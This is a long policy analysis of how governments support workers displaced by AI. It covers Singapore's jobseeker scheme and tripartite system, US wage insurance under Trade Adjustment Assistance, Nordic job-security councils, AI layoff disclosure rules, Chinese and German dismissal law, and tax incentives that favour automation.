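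According to People Matters, about two-thirds of the people who lost jobs between January and July 2025 and got the taskforce's help before leaving found work within six months, compared with a recent rate of 54% to 61% for retrenched residents. Selection bias may explain some of the gap. For example, firms that give more notice may also treat their staff better in other ways.

Many retrenched workers still leave without help finding a job. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Earlier employment facilitation for retrenched workers* (2026) covers firms that notified the government before the workers' last day. In 2025, 74% of these firms arranged help with finding a job, and 82% of affected workers in the firms that arranged it received it. If the firms were all about the same size, about 61% of affected workers across all the notifying firms received help.

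The MP who requested these figures also asked whether firms with large public grants would have to give earlier notice. The ministry replied that the existing rule applies to all employers with ten or more workers, whether or not they receive grants. In August, unions, employers and officials were still discussing earlier notice as part of a review of the Employment Act.

### Financial support for jobseekers

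In April 2025 Singapore introduced SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, which pays people who lost their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. To qualify, they must have earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average and worked for at least six of the previous 12 months.

More than 7,200 people applied for Singapore's Jobseeker Support scheme between April and August 2025, and the government approved 40% of the applications, according to The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025). The three main reasons for rejection were that applicants had not lost their jobs involuntarily, had earned too much or had not worked for long enough. Raising the income limit would therefore help only some of the rejected applicants, and it would not help graduates who have never had a job, because they don't meet the work requirement.

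The limit excludes most of the experienced white-collar workers whom the committees expect AI to affect. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026) shows that about 4,200 resident professionals, managers, executives and technicians aged 45 to 59 lost their jobs in 2025, up from 3,200 in 2024. Fewer than half were back in work within six months. Only about 20% of those in this group who lost jobs in 2023 and 2024 would have been eligible for the scheme.

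The committees want it to cover more professionals, managers and executives (PMEs). Patrick Tay, an MP from the ruling People's Action Party, suggested an income limit of S$8,400 a month, the median gross income of resident PMEs (Petir, *PAP MPs call for an AI transition with no jobless growth*, 2026, on the party's website). About half of PMEs earn more than the median, so many would still not qualify.

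The payments are also small. They average at most S$1,000 a month, which replaces 20% of a S$5,000 salary and 12% of a S$8,400 salary. That might give people a few more weeks to look for a suitable job, but it won't cover most mortgages. In September the ministry ruled out adding help with childcare or housing loans to the scheme, saying people could apply to other agencies.

The government has good reason to be careful, because higher benefits can lead people to search longer for work. But longer searches are partly the aim, since the ministry wants to stop people rushing into unsuitable jobs. Someone who used to earn S$8,000 has more to lose from a bad choice than someone who earned S$3,000.

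In November 2026 the government was considering paying more people, and paying them for longer, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026). The government had promised details soon but had not yet announced a new limit.

### The merged skills and jobs agency

On 1 July 2026 the government merged SkillsFuture Singapore and Workforce Singapore into the Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA), which can advise someone on a course and then help them look for a job that uses it. It should also be able to see more easily which courses lead to work. Demand for this help has grown quickly. Workforce Singapore and its partners assisted 127,000 people in 2017 and 355,000 in 2025.

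In September the agency launched more than 200 AI courses. Xinhua's *Singapore launches over 200 courses to boost AI readiness* (2026) also mentions a quiz to help people choose a course, a new advice centre and a website for employers. Citizens who take one of the selected courses get premium AI tools free for six months. The manpower minister told parliament in May that tying the subscriptions to courses would direct them to people serious about learning. The tools also let students practise, which a 20-minute online lesson does not. The training arm of the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the union federation, plans to provide more than a million AI training places over the next few years.

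Workers most often say they lack time to train, a problem that free courses don't solve. In an NTUC survey included in the Review, more than half of 492 workers who felt they had not trained enough said they lacked the time, while only about a quarter said they lacked government funding. In another survey, half of small and medium-sized firms said that a shortage of staff made training difficult, since someone has to cover for the person who is away.

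For PMEs, the committees also want to use private employment agencies, which may know about senior jobs that never appear on a public website, and pay them partly by results. Paying by results could encourage agencies to focus on people who would soon have found work anyway, as the performance rules of the American Job Training Partnership Act did. The government could reduce that risk by paying more for placing people who have been out of work longer.

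### The clause on structural change

The committees say the government should "consider more structural changes" to share the gains fairly if AI causes more severe or widespread disruption than expected. They add that the benefits cannot go only to people with capital. These changes could mean higher taxes on profits, public ownership of shares in AI companies or a new system of social insurance, but the Review doesn't name any of them.

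It also doesn't define severe disruption. The government could use the unemployment rate, the number of retrenchments or the share of national income that goes to wages, but these could differ widely in how much disruption they show. If firms stopped hiring graduates but dismissed nobody, for example, retrenchments would stay low. The committees also don't say who would decide that a new policy was needed or how soon it would have to follow.

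In May 2026 parliament debated a motion calling for an AI transition with "no jobless growth". gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026) explains this as raising productivity without raising unemployment. This goal is measurable, but unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work. The Review warns that a long or difficult job search could push people in their 40s and 50s out of the labour force early. The government could then meet its goal even if many of them lost their livelihoods.

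There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because nobody knows what form the disruption will take, and a badly chosen threshold could trigger an expensive policy at the wrong time or not at all. But a new tax or insurance scheme takes years to design and set up, so the government could prepare detailed options now and publish the figures it will watch, without promising to act at a particular number. The main text of the Review calls on the government to develop structural measures "proactively", which is stronger than the summary's wording.

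### Retrenchments and hiring in 2026

Retrenchments in Singapore rose from 3,830 in the first quarter of 2026 to 4,620 in the second (AsiaOne, *Retrenchments rise in Q2 as firms restructure*, 2026). Early figures show 4,800 in the third quarter, the highest since late 2020, according to Lim's *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026* (2026). That is still only about two for every 1,000 employees.

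The wider labour market looks healthier. Xinhua's *Singapore employment growth accelerates to 27,700 in Q3* (2026) reports that total employment grew by 27,700 in the third quarter and that unemployment was 2% overall and 3% among residents. The share of firms planning to hire rose from 30.5% in August to 42.3% in September. However, most of the new jobs went to non-residents, especially in construction and manufacturing. Resident employment grew mainly in essential and public services.

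These figures can't show how many people lost their jobs to AI. Firms most often gave reorganisation as the reason for retrenchments, and reorganisation could mean replacing staff with software, moving work abroad or merging departments. Retrenchments were high in information and communications, finance and manufacturing. The first two do a lot of work that AI can help with, but all three depend on foreign demand, which was weak.

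In the second quarter of 2026, 54.9% of retrenched residents were back in work within six months, down from 60.7% in the first quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Weighs Longer Jobless Aid as Re-employment Slows* (2026). The rate was about the same as in the third quarter of 2025, when it was 54.3%.

The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Re-entry for retrenched workers* (2026) describes the average time people take to find a new job as broadly stable, at 2.6 months in 2025 and 2.5 in 2024. This average must leave out people who were still looking, because more than 40% of retrenched residents had no job after six months. It could therefore stay the same even if many more people never found work.

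New graduates are also having a harder time finding work. The committees attribute this to cautious hiring and to longer-term changes in the economy, including AI's effect on entry-level work. Nearly three in five employers surveyed by the national employers' federation planned to freeze headcount in 2026 (Mothership, 2026). Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, has also noticed "job hugging", when workers stay in their jobs because they doubt they could find anything better. That leaves fewer openings for people starting out.

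The government opened its graduate traineeship scheme to the class of 2026 and is considering longer, more structured traineeships (Ng, 2026, *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*). A longer traineeship could give junior accountants time to learn the judgement they used to learn by checking invoices. It would help less if firms used trainees as cheap labour and then didn't hire them.

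### Unions, employers and the opposition

Supporters of the plan put much of their faith in Singapore's "tripartite" system, in which the government, unions and employers negotiate labour policy. The three now discuss AI, job redesign and training in a new Tripartite Jobs Council. The union can hear about a firm's plans early, the employer can explain what skills it needs, and the government can pay for training. In *Responsible retrenchment should build on Singapore’s tripartite approach*, Hao (2026) argues that managing job transitions better would strengthen trust between workers and employers.

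However, the system relies heavily on advice. Official guidance tells firms to consider moving or retraining staff first, and to retrench only as a last resort. In August the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Retrenchment* (2026) called these "norms" and said the ministry would consider strengthening them as part of the Employment Act review.

Some employers seem to avoid calling job losses retrenchments. In June the NTUC said it was concerned about companies that ask staff to apply for jobs abroad and present this as a new opportunity. By October the government was planning clearer guidance on what counts as retrenchment. It was also considering action against employers that could afford to pay retrenchment benefits but didn't, according to Wong's *Manpower Ministry reviews retrenchment measures amid signs of softening labour market* (2026).

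The opposition Workers' Party wants firmer guarantees, and in August its MPs called for minimum retrenchment benefits and unemployment insurance. CNA's *WP asks for 'updated growth model' that benefits workers* (2026) reports a minister's reply that the Review already makes similar recommendations. That is only partly true. The Review recommends paying Jobseeker Support to more people and studying other ways to smooth income losses, but a legal minimum would do more for someone whose employer refuses to pay a retrenchment benefit. The government has said it will consult unions and employers before deciding whether to legislate.

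Two Workers' Party MPs also made proposals for graduates during the March budget debate. Gerald Giam proposed wage subsidies for smaller firms that hire graduates, and Jamus Lim, an economist, proposed a national apprenticeship programme. The Ministry of Manpower (2026) answered that both ideas were in line with its existing schemes, such as AI apprenticeships and work-study programmes. Employers join those schemes voluntarily, and a firm that has frozen hiring is unlikely to join without a larger subsidy.

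Job redesign is the part of the plan that the government controls least. Goh Choon Phong, the chief executive of Singapore Airlines and a member of the Review's committee on skills, warns that employers may not see at first what AI can do for them and may need help to use workers' new skills. An AI course changes very little if the clerk who took it returns to the same tasks and manager. Government grants can pay for a redesign project, but the firm decides how many people it needs afterwards.

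### Advantages of a small state

Singapore can carry out a plan like this more easily than most countries. The prime minister chairs the AI council, one national agency handles training and job matching, and the same party has governed since 1959. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the states and hundreds of local workforce boards to do the same.

The union federation is also unusually close to the government. Its head, Ng Chee Meng, is a ruling-party MP and introduced the motion on jobless growth. This closeness makes cooperation easier, but it may make it harder for a union leader to oppose the government when talks fail. In many countries, unions would refuse such an arrangement, or employers have no single organisation that could negotiate for them.

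Distance is also less of an obstacle in Singapore, where a clerk can take a job at almost any hospital without moving house. In a large country, a career bridge might have to cover a family's moving costs as well.

Singapore also relies heavily on foreign workers, whose permission to stay usually depends on having a job. If AI reduces the demand for labour, the government can issue fewer work passes, and some of the people who lose their jobs will leave the country and no longer count in its unemployment figures. This protects residents but moves part of the burden abroad, and it isn't an option for a country whose workers are nearly all citizens.

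Other governments could still copy the confidential early notices, the merged agency or the idea of planning a worker's next job before the current one ends. Singapore's strategy of becoming a trusted AI hub would be much harder to copy, because Singapore needs only a tiny share of the world's AI business to make a noticeable difference to its economy. The United States or India would need a far larger share for the same effect, and each country's share will shrink as more compete.

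## Income support and wage insurance for people changing jobs

Displaced workers still have to pay rent while they look for a job or take a course, so their options often depend on their savings. According to Equitable Growth, 37% of Americans could not cover a $400 purchase with cash. Someone in that position may have to take the first job offered, because waiting for a better one could mean months without pay.

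Long courses are even harder to afford. Suppose a laid-off claims handler wants to spend two years training as a nurse, and her household needs $3,000 a month. Even if tuition is free, she has to find $72,000 to live on. She may well choose a 12-week course that leads to a worse job, or start the long one and drop out, as some trainees in the American voucher trial did when they ran short of money.

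In the United States a layoff often ends a family's health insurance too. The country has no programme for the long-term unemployed, and the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls the loss of health insurance the main obstacle to one. People can usually stay on their old employer's plan if they pay the employer's share of the cost as well as their own. KFF, a health research organisation, put the average cost of a family plan at almost $27,000 in 2025, or about $2,250 a month. According to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, unemployment insurance in Florida pays at most $275 a week, or about $1,200 a month, and stops after 12 weeks.

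### What each payment encourages

Unemployment insurance pays people while they look for work. It lets them turn down a bad offer, but it also gives them a reason to delay taking a full-time job, because the payments stop when they accept one. Wage insurance starts only after a worker takes a lower-paid job, and covers part of the difference between the old wage and the new one for a limited time. Paid study leave replaces wages while someone takes a course, sometimes before they have lost a job.

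Suppose a woman who used to earn $60,000 a year gets $500 a week in unemployment insurance, and an employer offers her a job at $45,000 a year, or $865 a week. Accepting it would raise her income by $365 a week before tax. If wage insurance covers half of the $15,000 gap, it adds another $144 a week, raising the gain to $509.

That extra push helps her if $45,000 is the best she could hope for, but harms her if another month of searching would have turned up a job at $55,000. NBER's research summary *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* raises the same worry that the payments could lead to worse job matches and to low wages that persist after the payments stop. Employers might also offer less, since a worker whose wage is $1,000 lower loses only $500 while the insurance lasts. This is more likely in a national scheme, where employers could assume that most applicants had cover, than in a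 small one, where few employers would know which applicants did.

Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job. Neither wage insurance nor unemployment insurance helps most new graduates, because they have no previous wage to insure. Study leave could help people who are still employed, but only if a suitable course exists.

### Wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for nearly twenty years as a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Congress created a restrictive version in 2002 and replaced it with a more flexible one in 2009.

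Workers qualified if they were at least 50, came from a workplace whose TAA petition the government had approved, and had found a new job paying no more than $50,000 a year. The scheme paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. (For petitions filed between May 2009 and early 2011, the limits were $55,000 and $12,000.)

A 54-year-old whose pay falls from $48,000 to $36,000, for example, loses $12,000 a year. Half of that is $6,000 a year, or $12,000 over two years, but the cap limits her total payment to $10,000. She gets back 42% of what she loses in those two years and nothing after that.

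The scheme would have excluded many of the people AI may displace. An analyst whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would lose more than twice as much as the woman in the example but receive nothing, because the new job pays more than $50,000. A 45-year-old would be too young to qualify, whatever the job.

The government has approved no new petitions since TAA lapsed on 1 July 2022, although workers already approved could keep their benefits. Equitable Growth reports that the second Trump administration has proposed ending the programme.

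### Evidence from the age limit

The age limit gave economists a way to test the scheme. A 51-year-old and a 49-year-old who lost their jobs at the same factory had similar prospects, but only the older one could get wage insurance. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings, and compared workers on either side of the limit.

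In the first two years after losing their jobs, eligible workers were between 8 and 17 percentage points more likely to be employed. Over four years they earned roughly $18,000 more in total. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, and little from finding better-paid jobs. So the payments don't seem to have pushed people into jobs that left them worse off, at least within four years.

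Hyman and colleagues also calculate that the scheme paid for itself, even on conservative assumptions. Their summary for the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), explains that workers collected fewer benefits and paid tax on their extra earnings. For example, if someone receiving $400 a week in benefits returns to work six months earlier than they otherwise would, the government saves $10,400, slightly more than the largest possible wage insurance payment.

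This result may not carry over to a scheme for workers displaced by AI. Workers on TAA could draw benefits for far longer than other unemployed people, so the government saved a lot when one of them found a job early. In Florida, where a worker can draw at most $3,300, the government would save much less. A national wage insurance scheme could still be worthwhile there, but the extra tax would have to cover more of the cost.

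The employment effect is the effect of being eligible, whether or not a worker claimed. If only a third of eligible workers claimed, and the scheme made no difference to the rest, the effect on claimants would be between 24 and 51 percentage points. The upper end is hard to believe for a payment of at most $10,000. Knowing about the insurance may have made people search harder even if they never used it, or the true effect may be near the lower end.

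Workers whose petitions failed provide a check, because they could not get wage insurance at any age. A chart in the NBER summary shows that, in this group, workers just above and just below the age limit earned almost the same for the first five quarters. By the end of the fourth year, though, the older workers had earned about $14,000 less. That could be chance. It could also mean that earnings fall after 50 for reasons unrelated to TAA (disability benefits become easier to get at that age, for instance), in which case the $18,000 estimate is too low. Either way, the four-year result is less certain than the early one.

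Canada tested a similar policy in the 1990s, in an experiment mentioned in an earlier paper by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues. The experiment offered displaced workers in five cities, chosen by lottery, three-quarters of the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. The offer only slightly raised the share who did so, and the random selection makes this result hard to dismiss.

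The American evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people near 50 who mostly worked in manufacturing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends designing and piloting wage insurance now, because nobody knows how severe AI's effects will be. A pilot could assign places by lottery and include younger and better-paid workers, whom neither Trade Adjustment Assistance nor its evaluations covered.

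### Sweden's councils and study support

In Sweden, most employers have a collective agreement under which they pay well under 1% of their wage bill to a job-security council, run jointly by unions and employers. The main council for white-collar workers in private firms, TRR, dates from 1974. When a firm announces redundancies, an adviser contacts the workers, often during their notice period, and helps them look for work, choose a course or start a business. This help does not depend on whether trade or technology caused the redundancies.

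The councils report that most of their clients find new work within a year. These figures have no control group, and many of the clients are experienced people with steady work histories. The early contact is probably worth copying, but the placement rates don't show how much it achieves.

In 2022 Sweden added paid study support for mid-career workers. It was part of a bargain in which unions accepted looser dismissal rules and employers accepted more help for workers who wanted to change occupation. People aged 27 to 62 can apply if they have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years. They can study full-time for up to 44 weeks, or part-time for longer, and receive up to 80% of their wages, subject to a ceiling. Many workers with collective agreements get a top-up, and everyone who qualifies can also borrow.

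Applicants don't need to have lost their jobs. A bookkeeper who expects software to take over her work can study while she still has a job to return to, much as in Singapore. The course must improve her job prospects, and her job-security council can give an opinion on whether it will.

Tens of thousands of people applied in the first year, more than the system could handle, and many were still waiting for a decision when their courses began. An employee can't sensibly ask for a year's leave without knowing whether she will have an income, so she may lose her place on the course if the decision comes late. This is a real example of the queue in Levy Yeyati's model, and it formed when unemployment was not especially high.

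The first students began in January 2023, so researchers have only about three years of earnings to study, even for the earliest graduates. Any evaluation must also address selection bias, since a person who arranges a year of study around a job and a family is probably more determined than most. Comparing applicants who got a decision in time with those who got it too late might avoid this bias.

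### Denmark's mixture of easy dismissal and generous support

Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, and in return the state and the unemployment funds offer a lot of help. Fund members can receive up to 90% of their former wage for up to two years, but a cap means that well-paid workers get a much smaller share. Recipients must look for work and take part in training or other programmes. In a 2023 study of mass layoffs in seven European countries, Antoine Bertheau and colleagues found that workers who lost their jobs in Denmark and Sweden had the smallest earnings losses. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because fewer workers found new jobs. The study can't show how much of this difference is due to policy, since a healthy economy also helps people find work and helps a country afford generous benefits.

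### American proposals in 2026

Most American proposals start with unemployment insurance, which every state already runs but which works badly for many people. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, describes eligible workers who never apply because the rules are confusing or the forms are too difficult. It also says that benefits are too low and end too soon for someone whose whole occupation is shrinking. Several states have shortened them further. According to The New York Times, the share of jobless workers who receive any benefits is close to a record low.

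In October 2026 Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would set national minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Payments could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with a usual maximum of 26 weeks.

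That trigger suits an ordinary recession better than job losses from AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. If AI put 2 million more Americans out of work, the rate would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points, and a paralegal who had been looking for work for seven months would still not qualify for the full 52 weeks.

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, uses a different trigger. It would guarantee a basic benefit nationwide and expand support automatically when layoffs spike. But Kaymak found that people in exposed occupations were taking longer to find jobs, not that layoffs had risen, so a trigger based on layoffs might never be met. How long people in each occupation stay unemployed would be a better signal, though the household survey may be too small to measure this by occupation.

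Third Way also wants federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers. The idea has a long history at Brookings. In 2005, the economist Robert Litan and two co-authors proposed it in response to concerns about offshoring. Litan (2016), in *Wage insurance*, presented it as a policy both parties could support. In October 2026, he proposed a costed version for AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

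The cost of any such scheme depends mostly on how many people qualify. If a million workers a year received TAA's maximum of $10,000, the scheme would cost $10 billion, or about $59 for each member of the American labour force. With five million recipients, it would cost nearly $300 each. Raising the cap to cover better-paid people would add more. Replacing half the loss for someone whose pay fell from $100,000 to $75,000 would cost $25,000 over two years.

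For comparison, a million offers of training would cost about $13 billion at Anthropic's average. Wage insurance pays workers directly, so there is less doubt that they benefit. Governments still need to learn how much it speeds up the return to work, because that determines the net cost.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring workers into contact with unions. There is some precedent in the Nordic countries, where many unemployment funds have close links to unions. American unions would start from a much weaker position, since fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to one, and the workers most exposed to AI are among the least likely to be members. Unions might also put their own members first.

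Critics on the right doubt that the government should expand support. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions idle. The New York Post opinion article *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026) says that Washington already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 programmes for people on low incomes, and warns that a new scheme could lead to fraud like that seen during the pandemic.

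The warning about idleness applies somewhat to long unemployment benefits, but very little to wage insurance, which pays only people who are working. Fraud is a more practical concern. The pandemic scheme for self-employed people was easy to cheat because applicants could report their own lost income without an employer confirming it. Wage insurance is harder to cheat because the old and new employers both report what they paid. Officials would still have trouble telling whether someone earned less because of a lower hourly wage or because they had chosen shorter hours, since most states record quarterly earnings but not hours.

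### Proving that AI was the cause

TAA's investigators could look up import figures, but establishing that AI caused someone to lose their job would be much harder. Suppose an accounting firm buys AI software, leaves six vacancies unfilled, loses a client to a cheaper rival that uses more AI, and then dismisses four clerks. The clerks might blame the software while the firm blames the lost client, and both could have contributed to the dismissals.

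A benefit that depended on whether AI caused the job loss would also change what people said about the cause. Workers would want the employer to name AI. Some employers would agree because they would lose nothing and look modern, and others would refuse for fear of bad publicity. Deciding eligibility could also take months, as it often did under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

The simplest response is to cover job loss whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that unemployment insurance should be ready for any shock, since nobody knows whom AI will affect. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, likewise calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason" in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*. The wage insurance proposed in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard,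 Warren and Litan, 2005) was meant for structural shifts "of whatever form", which would have included AI.

Supporting everyone who loses a job costs more than supporting only those displaced by AI. Companies blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, so a scheme for everyone in those cuts would have roughly five times as many potential claimants as one limited to cuts blamed on AI. But a clerk whose employer moved her job abroad has the same bills as one whose employer automated it, and it is hard to justify helping only the second. A government that wants to limit spending could instead require several years in the old job or a fall in pay of at least 10%, both of which officials can check from payroll records.

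Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI does not justify leaving today's workers without help. The argument is most convincing for policies, such as general unemployment insurance, that would be useful even if AI displaced very few people.

### When pay never recovers

Even insurance that covers every cause of job loss may end before the worker's losses do. In the Pennsylvania study, displaced workers' earnings were still about 25% below their old level years later. Someone whose pay drops from $60,000 to $45,000 at 50 and who works until 65 loses $225,000. TAA's $10,000 would have replaced about 4% of that.

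Supporters of wage insurance can reply that a quick return to work limits the damage, because long unemployment makes it harder to get hired. The American evidence partly supports this, but the earnings gain came mainly from extra months in work, and the evidence doesn't show that people returned to their old wage.

Paying half of that worker's wage gap until she turned 65 would cost a government $112,500, more than 11 times TAA's maximum, or over $112 billion for a million such workers. It would also be odd if, perhaps a decade after her wage fell, she were still paid according to a job that no longer existed while a colleague who had always earned $45,000 got nothing.

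Repeated displacement makes this worse. Brookings expects that people may need income replacement several times in a career. If the same worker loses the $45,000 job two years later and finds another at $36,000, a new claim would cover half of the $9,000 drop but none of the earlier $15,000 drop. Because each claim starts from a lower wage, the insurance cushions each drop but is never based on her total loss of $24,000.

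The economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a two-tier plan for both kinds of loss in *Resilient by Design*. The first tier would give workers who lose jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second would guarantee an income if AI caused large and lasting joblessness. Marinescu notes that research generally finds support has only limited effects on people's willingness to work, and that these effects matter less when jobs are scarce. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also matches the response to the scenario, including one in which displacement is permanent.

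Two years into a slump, governments may not be able to tell from the statistics whether a shortage of jobs is temporary or permanent. They could avoid a national decision by moving people to the second tier individually, for example after 18 months of searching and a completed course. Some of them would have needed only a few more months to find work, and the government would have paid them more than necessary. That seems a smaller mistake than telling a 58-year-old to keep retraining for jobs that aren't coming back.

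## Layoff rules, automation taxes and conditions on subsidies

Retraining and income support mostly reach workers after an employer has decided to cut jobs. Governments can also try to influence that decision by making employers explain layoffs, limiting dismissals or changing what it costs to automate.

### AI questions on layoff notices

American employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under a 1988 law known as WARN, and some states have stricter versions. New York's covers companies with at least 50 employees, generally when 25 or more people at one site lose their jobs, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Employers there must file a form with the state at least 90 days before the layoff, whereas Singapore lets employers notify the government after telling their staff. In March 2025 New York became the first state to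 ask about AI on its form, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The National Law Review explains that employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology.

In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none of them cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

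Companies are more willing to mention AI outside the New York notices. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that Challenger counted 54,694 announced job cuts blamed on AI nationally from January to November 2025, just under 5% of all announced cuts. At that rate, employers would have attributed about 1,300 of the job losses in the New York notices to AI. A few large firms may account for most of the national figure, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Employers also have a reason to tell investors that AI is making them more efficient while telling the state that they are restructuring.

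But AI layoffs may really have been rare. When the New York Fed surveyed businesses in its region, very few reported laying anyone off because of AI, though some had cut back on hiring. Firms had less reason to hide AI's role in a survey than in a layoff notice, which can attract publicity.

The form also misses small cuts. Molly Kinder, who co-chairs a state commission on the future of work, expects office jobs to disappear one or two at a time (LaMantia, 2026, *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*). A nurses' union says a Bronx hospital cut 12 nursing jobs because of AI (TechSpot, 2026, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*). A cut of that size does not require a notice by itself.

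New York's legislature passed a bill to fill this gap in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

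Two other states have copied the layoff question. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027. California will also publish a statewide summary every quarter. But the law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the state left its 60-day notice period, size thresholds and penalties unchanged. Workers there will therefore get no extra time to look for new jobs.

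### The federal reporting bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, want regular reports instead of a question that only appears when a firm makes a large cut. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), listed companies and federal agencies would report four numbers to the Department of Labor every quarter:

- people they laid off substantially because of AI
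- people they hired substantially because of AI
- recently occupied posts they decided not to refill because of AI
- people they were retraining because of AI

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end and decide which large private companies also had to report.

The count of unfilled posts would be particularly useful, because AI seems to have slowed hiring more than it has raised layoffs. But the count covers only posts that someone held during the previous quarter. If a growing bank planned to hire 50 extra graduates but bought software instead, its report wouldn't include those jobs. The bill also doesn't define "substantially" or set a penalty for false answers, so it could have the same problem as New York's checkbox.

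The Senate sent the bill to a committee in November 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Neither had become law by 3 December 2026.

A competing bill from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper would require employers to say whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but it relies more on government surveys. At a hearing described in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Collecting this data seems more promising than asking employers why they cut jobs, because researchers could compare the number of claims handlers at insurers that adopted AI with the number at insurers that did not. They would still have to allow for other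 differences between the two groups.

### Dismissal law in China and Germany

Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone with 30 days' notice if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the employment contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Several disputes have been about whether adopting AI counts as such a change. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authority publicised the case of a map-data collector who was dismissed after his employer switched to AI and closed his department. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so the dismissal was unlawful. In a case that a Hangzhou court publicised in 2026, a technology company offered an employee a different job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled against the company, partly because it found the 40% pay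 cut unreasonable.

These rulings fall short of a ban on replacing workers with AI, although news reports have sometimes presented them as one. Published cases guide other Chinese courts but don't bind them. The same labour law allows collective layoffs on the ground of major technological innovation, provided the employer first tries changing people's contracts, consults staff and reports its plan to the authorities.

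The rulings make individual dismissals more expensive. Standard severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal costs twice that. For someone with ten years' service on 25,000 yuan a month, the difference is 250,000 yuan. If the software saves the company 15,000 yuan a month, the company recovers that amount in about 17 months. A company that expects to use the software for five years may decide to pay the higher amount.

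Germany gives workers a say earlier. Where employees have elected a works council, the employer must tell it in good time about plans to introduce AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must also negotiate with the council before a major change such as closing a department. The council can't veto the closure, but it can usually insist on a "social plan", which might include severance, transfers or retraining. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board can impose a plan.

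German courts rarely question an employer's decision to automate, but they check whether the job has really gone and whether the company has another suitable vacancy. An employer choosing between similar workers must also consider their age, length of service, dependants and disabilities.

Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council. Neither country's rules help graduates who can't find a job, and they may slightly reduce their chances, because a firm that expects to need fewer people in three years will hesitate to hire someone who would be expensive to dismiss.

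### How the tax system can favour machines

Employers pay tax on wages but often get tax relief on equipment. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that this leads American firms to automate too much. They estimated the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts, mainly because firms could deduct the cost of equipment sooner. In 2025 Congress made immediate deductions for most equipment permanent.

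In a simplified example, a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year, including $12,500 in tax. Software could do the same work for $46,000, including $2,300 in tax. The employer saves $4,000 by switching, but if the clerk finds no other job, the government loses $10,200 in revenue. Employer and government together are $6,200 worse off, before counting the clerk's lost pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" automation, because it replaces people without being much better than they were.

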